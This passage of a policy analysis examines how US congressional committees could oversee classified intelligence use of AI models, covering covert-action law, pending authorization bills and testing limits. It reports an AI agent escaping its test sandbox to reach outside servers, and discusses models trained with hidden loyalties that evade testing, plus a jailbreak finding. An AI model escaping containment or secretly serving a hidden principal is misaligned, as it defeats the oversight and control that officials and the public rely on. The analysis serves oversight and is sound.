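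| Use of a model in a covert action | Usually the CIA | Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | A finding, normally reported before the action; written reasons and a 180-day review if restricted |

### What would change the answer

The legal category depends on what the government does with a model, so the same model can fall under several rules. In the Valdoria example, suppose a company gives the government a new model that is good at languages and at breaking into computers:

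- The NSA tests the model on a copy of the port's cargo software in Maryland. This is probably an intelligence activity under section 3092.
- The CIA has the model translate the shipping papers it buys from the customs clerk. This is also intelligence gathering, and probably too minor for a written notice.
- The CIA has the model write fake emails from the clerk's supervisor, which send the missiles to the wrong country. This is a covert action, so the president must sign a finding and normally report it before the first email goes out.
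- Military hackers use the model to change the ship's destination in the port's computers, on the defense secretary's orders. This is a traditional military activity, and the defense committees hear about it afterwards.

Even a finding for the fake emails might not mention AI. Section 3093 requires a finding to disclose outside parties but exempts government contractors, so the CIA could use a company's model without the finding revealing that a company was involved. Adding the model to an existing operation would require the president to notify Congress only if it counted as a significant change. Letting the model choose targets or send messages without human approval probably should count, because it could increase the risk of exposure or unintended harm.

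A model that a company builds for one particular operation is a harder case, because the statute does not say when preparation becomes part of a covert action. A general tool for writing persuasive messages in Valdorian does not need a finding while it is unused. If the CIA pays for a version trained to imitate the clerk's supervisor, the work looks more like the first stage of the covert action, which no agency may fund without a finding.

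Other events could require notice even if the partnership is not a covert action. If a foreign government stole classified test results from the NSA, the agency might have to report the theft as a significant failure. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive information about models could make federal systems a target. Directive 112 also covers activities likely to significantly affect Americans' privacy, which could include having a model search their communications.

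The directive also tells intelligence agencies to report the end of a significant contract. This could matter more under the June 5 memorandum, which directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If the CIA dropped an AI supplier for that reason, it should tell the intelligence committees, but the directive would not apply if the Army did the same.

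### What Congress has required so far

Congress passed the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025 as part of the annual defense act. The House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) quotes Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying the act would help the intelligence agencies compete by "encouraging the development and implementation of artificial intelligence."

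Section 6602 of the act requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says the two committees expected agencies to test a system in real-world conditions, set criteria for retraining it or taking it out of use, and record where its training data came from, as far as that information is readily available. The committees also thought agencies should try to examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before adopting the model.

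These are sensible steps, but the statement does not direct agencies to send their evaluations to the committees. Members would have to ask for them or wait for an agency to decide that a problem was significant enough to report.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

The Senate committee's next bill would require more reporting. The committee approved it on May 20, 2026, thirteen days before Trump signed the executive order. Title VII of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains eleven sections on AI. These would give the intelligence committees new information:

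| Section | What the committees would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | A report on a pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | At least 90 days before the three-year program ends |
| 702 | A report on the agencies' use of AI to support lethal targeting | Within 180 days of enactment |
| 705 | Classified reports on new or high-impact uses of AI that agencies are considering | Within 90 days of enactment, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
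| 707 and 708 | Briefings on research into accidental escalation and attacks by hostile AI systems | Within 180 days of enactment, or sooner if the research ends early |
| 709 | An assessment of the risks of an AI export license or international AI agreement | At least 90 days before approval |
| 710 | A report on how the government reviews security flaws in AI systems, and a briefing on software flaws that AI finds | Within 90 days of enactment |
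| 711 | Notice that an agency has waived a ban on certain models linked to sexual abuse images | Within seven days of the waiver |

Section 705 comes closest to requiring advance notice. Both full committees would receive each report, which would describe how an agency planned to use the technology, the risks it saw, the tests it had run and those it still needed. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee, promoted AI provisions that he said would bring transparency and accountability, including in decisions that could kill people, according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

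But the schedule leaves gaps. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the first report would be due by April 1 and the second by September 28. An agency could think of a new use in May and put it into service in June, between the two reports. Section 705 also covers only the agencies' own uses of AI, so it would not clearly apply to the NSA's tests of a company's unreleased model.

Section 701 would create a partnership in which the NSA shares classified warnings with AI companies about foreign attempts to steal or misuse their models. There is a good case for the program, because companies cannot defend themselves against threats they do not know about. But if the NSA took the full 180 days allowed to start it, the required report might not reach Congress until more than three years after the bill became law. Section 3092 would still apply in the meantime. The companies could share this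 intelligence only with other eligible AI providers and the intelligence agencies, unless the NSA authorized more. The section has no exception for Congress, so a company might need the NSA's permission to discuss a warning with a member.

Another part of the bill could weaken the general reporting duty. Current law says "intelligence" includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Section 609 would limit the word to those two categories, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Five Republican senators on the committee wrote that they wanted to keep the agencies out of purely domestic activities. But the change would make it easier for the NSA to argue that testing an American company's model is not an intelligence activity. Congress could prevent this by stating that the reporting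 duty covers classified AI testing.

The committee also complains in its report that separate compartments for Title 10 and Title 50 programs impede oversight. It was discussing space programs, where the defense committees have supported giving the intelligence committees one-time access to selected military secrets. A classified military AI program could pose the same problem, and the intelligence committees would probably need similar access to track a model's use when it moves from an intelligence agency to a military operation.

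The Senate committee approved the bill 14 to 3. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the three opponents, had proposed two amendments about classified activities that troubled him. The majority refused to consider them because the chairman ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline. Wyden said he had filed them five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider such an amendment. He did not identify the activities, so the public cannot tell whether they involved AI.

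The House committee approved its own bill in a closed meeting on July 20. The bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, write the NSA's AI Security Center into permanent law, and prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the unclassified text does not specify the AI funding. According to a passage of the bill quoted in the article, a "significant" amount of the intelligence budget does not appear in the documents agencies send to the committees. A committee could therefore approve more money for AI partnerships without being able to trace all the spending.

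The House bill would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. The Senate bill gives several duties to an officer with that title, but Federal News Network reports that the position does not exist in law and that it was unclear whether anyone held it.

Both intelligence bills were still pending in early December 2026. Congress could again attach the intelligence act to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's version was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

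On December 4, Congress was expected to release a final defense bill within days. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg on the timing, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three measures on AI chip exports. One would bar sales of some advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. If the final bill leaves out the Senate's AI provisions, the committees will have to rely mainly on section 3092 and their own questions to learn about classified work with AI companies.

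## Could the committees judge an AI partnership they were told about?

The committees could judge an AI partnership only in part. Officials can explain what it is for, which agency runs it and why they think it is legal, and members can weigh that as they would for any secret program. Judging the model itself is harder because it requires testing the model, reading the records of its use and examining how the company trained it, which few committee staff could do. The officials giving the briefing may not know the answers either, so they could be honest and still be wrong. In the surveillance and interrogation programs, by contrast, someone in the executive branch usually knew what members were missing.

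### What an overseer would need to establish

| Question | What officials can explain in a briefing | What it would take to check |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Past test results, and the tasks the agency has in mind | New tests of the same version, with the same tools, by people who did not build it |
| Who can use it and change it? | Which offices have access, and who approves changes | Access logs, a record of every change, and a security engineer to read them |
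| Whose instructions does it follow? | The written rules on whose orders come first | Tests with conflicting orders, plus the training data and records |
| Which limits did the company remove? | A list of the removed safeguards, with reasons | Putting the same requests to the commercial and government versions |
| Does the government use it on Americans? | The legal rules and internal policies | Logs of requests and answers, which an inspector general or committee staff could sample |

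Briefings are most useful for deliberate decisions, such as removing a safeguard, but a test can add information even about those. Suppose an official says the company removed only the safeguards that kept its model from analyzing malicious software. A tester could give the public and government versions the same 1,000 varied requests, most of them unrelated to software. If the public version refuses 600 and the government version refuses 50, the company removed much more than those safeguards.

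Members should be more cautious about claims that a model cannot do something, because testers may not have found the ability yet. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken out of the closed environment where the company was testing its hacking skills. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an official had assured Congress a month earlier that the test environment was secure, the official might well have believed it.

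A briefing is a poor way to learn whether the government uses a model on Americans, because the answer depends on what thousands of employees type into it. The White House's review framework reportedly requires user logs, which would help, but a list of users does not include what they asked the model.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes AI in national security as one black box inside another. A black box is a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how it works. Classification hides the program from the public and most of Congress, and the model's complexity hides its reasoning even from the officials who run the program. A member of Congress who is briefed on the program still cannot see why the model gave a particular answer.

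In 2026, according to a letter to President Trump from House Judiciary Democrats (2026), the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. As the military prepared to intercept the ship, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A committee that received only the finished report would probably have had no reason to ask about a chatbot.

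A lawyer who read John Yoo's memo on warrantless surveillance could find the part of the statute it had left out, but an engineer cannot find a flaw in a model's reasoning by reading the billions of numbers inside it. AI is easier to oversee than people in one respect, though Deeks's comparison can make it sound harder. A tester can put the same question to a model a thousand times under different conditions, which is impossible with an official such as William Casey. For this to work, the agency has to keep the model and its logs and let someone test it.

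### Models with hidden loyalties

Asking a model whose orders it follows may not reveal the truth. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone who controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty. The model would work normally for the agency using it while secretly serving one person or a small group, and it could pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. Their main worry is that leaders of governments or AI companies could use such models to seize power. A leader who tries this today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

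Ordinary testing could easily miss a hidden loyalty. Suppose a model acts on one in one of every 100,000 requests. A tester who tries 1,000 typical requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to try about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. Training records might be more useful, because a person who plants a loyalty has to change the training data or process.

There is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a model like this. Planting a loyalty in a model at a large company would probably require several engineers to keep quiet. It would be easier in a classified project where only a few people see the work. The government has raised a similar concern about companies in its litigation with Anthropic. An overseer would have reason to check for influence by both the company and officials.

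### What members have asked

On July 11, 2023, Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI, the second of three planned sessions. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* lists the Director of National Intelligence and the deputy defense secretary among the speakers. A session that large can show senators why a technology matters, but gives them little chance to examine a particular program.

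In 2026 members have mostly written letters. These are four of the main ones:

| Date | From | To | What they wanted | Reply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators | Six technology companies | The terms on which the Pentagon uses their models | April 3 |
| August 4 | Kirsten Gillibrand, Warner and three other Democratic senators | Cabinet secretaries and White House officials | The standards for restricting frontier models | Within 30 days |
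| Early October | Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal | The Treasury and Commerce secretaries, among others | Drafts of the review framework and records of contacts with industry | October 19 |
| October 28 | Democratic representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia | President Trump | Records of official chatbot use, and a briefing | November 11 |

Senator Mark Warner's March letters came closest to asking for what an overseer would need. He and other senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which had reportedly agreed in principle to let the military put their models to "any lawful use." They asked which models the Pentagon had and at what classification levels, and whether a company's contract limited what it could tell Congress. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for bulk surveillance of Americans,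 and requested the results. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), from Warner's office, lists all the questions.

In one question, the senators asked whether the companies had a procedure for engineers with security clearances who work alongside the military, if they see a model misused. Such an engineer might be unable to tell the company's chief executive, who has no clearance.

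In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped, Warner arranged to meet the chief executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. His spokesperson would not give the agenda.

The August letter followed a dispute over two Anthropic models. On June 12 the Commerce Department, citing a security concern it did not disclose, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality fast enough, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. The concern later turned out to be what the senators called a "narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Members could follow this dispute because customers lost access, but they probably would not have noticed a similar restriction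 on a version that only the government used.

*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists nine requests in the August letter. The senators asked which officials evaluate models, how those officials distinguish a fixable flaw from an unacceptable risk, and whether outside experts could help design the tests. The senators would accept a classified annex. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was well placed to lead the effort because she sits on both the intelligence and armed services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

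Warren and Blumenthal asked why the review had become weaker. Citing press reports, they wrote that a May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model it considered too dangerous. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the review became voluntary. The senators also asked for a 31-item questionnaire sent to companies and the companies' answers, and asked what happens when a model fails a test, according to 李's article *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

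Raskin and Garcia wrote after reports that Trump had consulted Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the later operation.

No substantive reply to any of these letters appears to be public. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that none of the offices that received the August letter immediately responded to its request for comment. The companies and agencies may have answered privately, especially if their answers were classified.

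The letters also had little legal force. Intelligence agencies must answer a request from either intelligence committee, but that duty doesn't extend to requests from five senators writing on their own. Warner would have needed the Republican majority's help to turn his questions into a formal request, and more help to issue a subpoena.

### Has either committee seen the framework?

No public record appears to show that either intelligence committee has received the framework for reviewing models. The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but Fortune (2026) reports that it did not disclose who had seen it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July. The day after the announcement, Warner and his colleagues released their letter asking for the government's standards, which suggests that he had not yet seen them.

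On September 9 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organizations urged Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold parts for security reasons but wrote that policymakers needed full access, and they copied the four party leaders in Congress. The document was still secret the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on October 6 (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

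The administration may have shown the rules to the committees privately without members saying so. If it has not, the NSA's overseers in Congress have never read rules that three companies edited. A member who hears that a model passed its review would have no way of knowing what the review required.

### Who would the committees rely on?

A committee without its own testers could ask the government's testers for help. The obvious choice is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

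CAISSI may be losing its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On November 8, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

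Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could soften or hold back CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and it needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

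There is no evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result, but a committee could not tell from a finished report if someone had. If CAISI found that a model would help an amateur break into a power grid, and the published summary called the risk "manageable," members would need the original results to see the difference. They would also need to speak to the testers without a White House official in the room. Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so committees can reasonably expect them to testify, but neither would be a neutral witness about his own office's decisions.

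The intelligence agencies have a similar conflict of interest. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* identifies Jay Clayton as both Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Some failures he must report to the intelligence committees could reflect badly on an AI policy he helps run.

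### A partnership that only eight members hear about

Suppose the CIA hires an AI company to help divert the missile shipments through Valdoria. The company trains a version of its model to pose as port officials, write to clerks and alter cargo records. This is a covert action, so the president signs a finding on March 1 and limits notice to the Gang of Eight.

| Date | What the eight hear | What they cannot check | What they can do |
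|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The model has passed its tests, and a CIA officer approves every message. The finding does not have to name the company. | What the tests covered, and whether the officer reads each message or just clicks "approve" | Ask who built the model, who has copies and which safeguards are gone; object to the president |
| May | Nothing. The CIA now lets the model send routine messages by itself, and its lawyers do not consider this a significant change. | That anything has changed | Nothing, unless they asked in March to hear about this step |
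| July | The model has diverted four shipments. | Whether it also wrote to a shipping agent who lives in Baltimore | Ask whether it has contacted anyone in the United States, and request the logs |
| August 28 | The president renews the restriction with a new statement of reasons. | Whether the operation still matches the March briefing, on which they took no notes | Tell the full committees, or ask to bring in an engineer with a clearance |

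The eight would have their best opportunity in March. They could borrow an idea from the Senate committee's 1984 agreement with the CIA and list the steps they want to hear about in advance, such as the CIA letting the model act without approval, removing another safeguard or giving a copy to a different agency. They would have to write the list without technical advice, and the president could refuse their request.

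The CIA would have a good reason for secrecy. If Valdoria's police learned that the supervisor's messages came from a machine, they would look for the clerk who obeyed them. But an engineer could check much of the model without knowing about the clerk. She could test whether it stops when told to and whether it writes to people not on its approved list. The training data might reveal which country the operation concerns, so the CIA would still take some risk by involving her.

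### Who else might raise an alarm?

A secret project with a large company involves more people who might speak up than bribing one customs clerk does. Employees of AI companies have already spoken up. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a second letter, sent to the Senate on September 16. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats were demanding action after Axios described safety alarms inside leading AI companies.

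These examples are encouraging, but an engineer on a classified project has less freedom. She could go to prison for telling a reporter. A complaint through official channels may move slowly, and the one against Tulsi Gabbard was delayed for nine months.

Companies could also inform Congress themselves, but an executive order Trump signed on November 20, 2026, makes this riskier. Federal contractors must now notify the White House and the agency they work for of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal discussions confidential (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

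The administration argues that officials will share less with contractors if they expect those conversations to reach Congress. This is a reasonable concern about candid advice, but the order also gives the White House early warning of what members are asking. In an interview reported in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". Tillipman also pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contracts for complying with a congressional request. Warner had asked in March whether any contract limited what the companies could tell Congress, and since November an executive order has limited what federal contractors can tell it.

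A company that volunteers information to Congress might not violate the order, because the text Higham quotes covers requests from Congress. Few companies would want to test that after seeing how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

Material that companies publish for commercial reasons is also useful. OpenAI disclosed the July breach itself, and members learned a lot from the disclosure. But companies choose what to publish, and the coalition complained that they had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A company's public safety report may also contain little about a government version with fewer safeguards.

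Training a frontier model from scratch takes so much computing power that an agency could hardly do it without a large entry in its budget, which might make a secret program easier to notice. Adapting a model that a company has already built costs far less. The most worrying changes, such as removing a safeguard or planting a loyalty, might cost too little to attract a budget examiner's attention.

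Rival companies watch each other closely, and smaller ones complained when the White House shared its framework mainly with the largest. A rival might well expose favoritism in awarding contracts, but it is less likely to know what a competitor's model does on a classified network, and it probably wants government work of its own.

Outside researchers, by contrast, have good reason to publish what they find but can test only models they have access to. Committee staff could still compare their results with an agency's claims. If researchers can regularly get past a safeguard in a model's public version, a member should ask why an official is confident that the same safeguard works in the classified version.

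### A new majority in January 2027

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader will then belong to the opposition and can keep the president's bills off the floor. Warner and Jim Himes, now the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, would be in line to chair them.

A new chair could turn the questions in the unanswered letters from March and August into formal committee requests. If the agencies refused to answer, the committee could issue subpoenas. It could also ask for the framework, CAISSI's original test results and the logs of who used each model.

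The administration could still resist by telling contractors what to withhold and claiming executive privilege for much of the rest. A lawsuit as slow as the one over Donald McGahn's testimony would last nearly all of the new Congress's two years. Trump could also veto any new reporting requirement, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

AI will also compete with other investigations for Congress's attention. Higham lists several that Democrats are preparing, including inquiries into donations to White House construction projects and deals with drug companies, but none of her examples concerns AI. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, has advised his targets to "lawyer up." That approach may suit a corruption inquiry, but the intelligence committees would learn more about a model if agency engineers were willing to explain what they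 didn't understand about it.

Some Republicans might help. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September, Senator Todd Young of Indiana asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat in urging Clayton and Kratsios to take a more comprehensive approach to AI safety. Both senators wanted the government to take the risks more seriously, though neither was asking for the secret framework.

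The new chairs would also have to hire people who can test a model. Clearances are slow, so an engineer hired in January 2027 might not see a classified system until 2028, less than a year before the next election.
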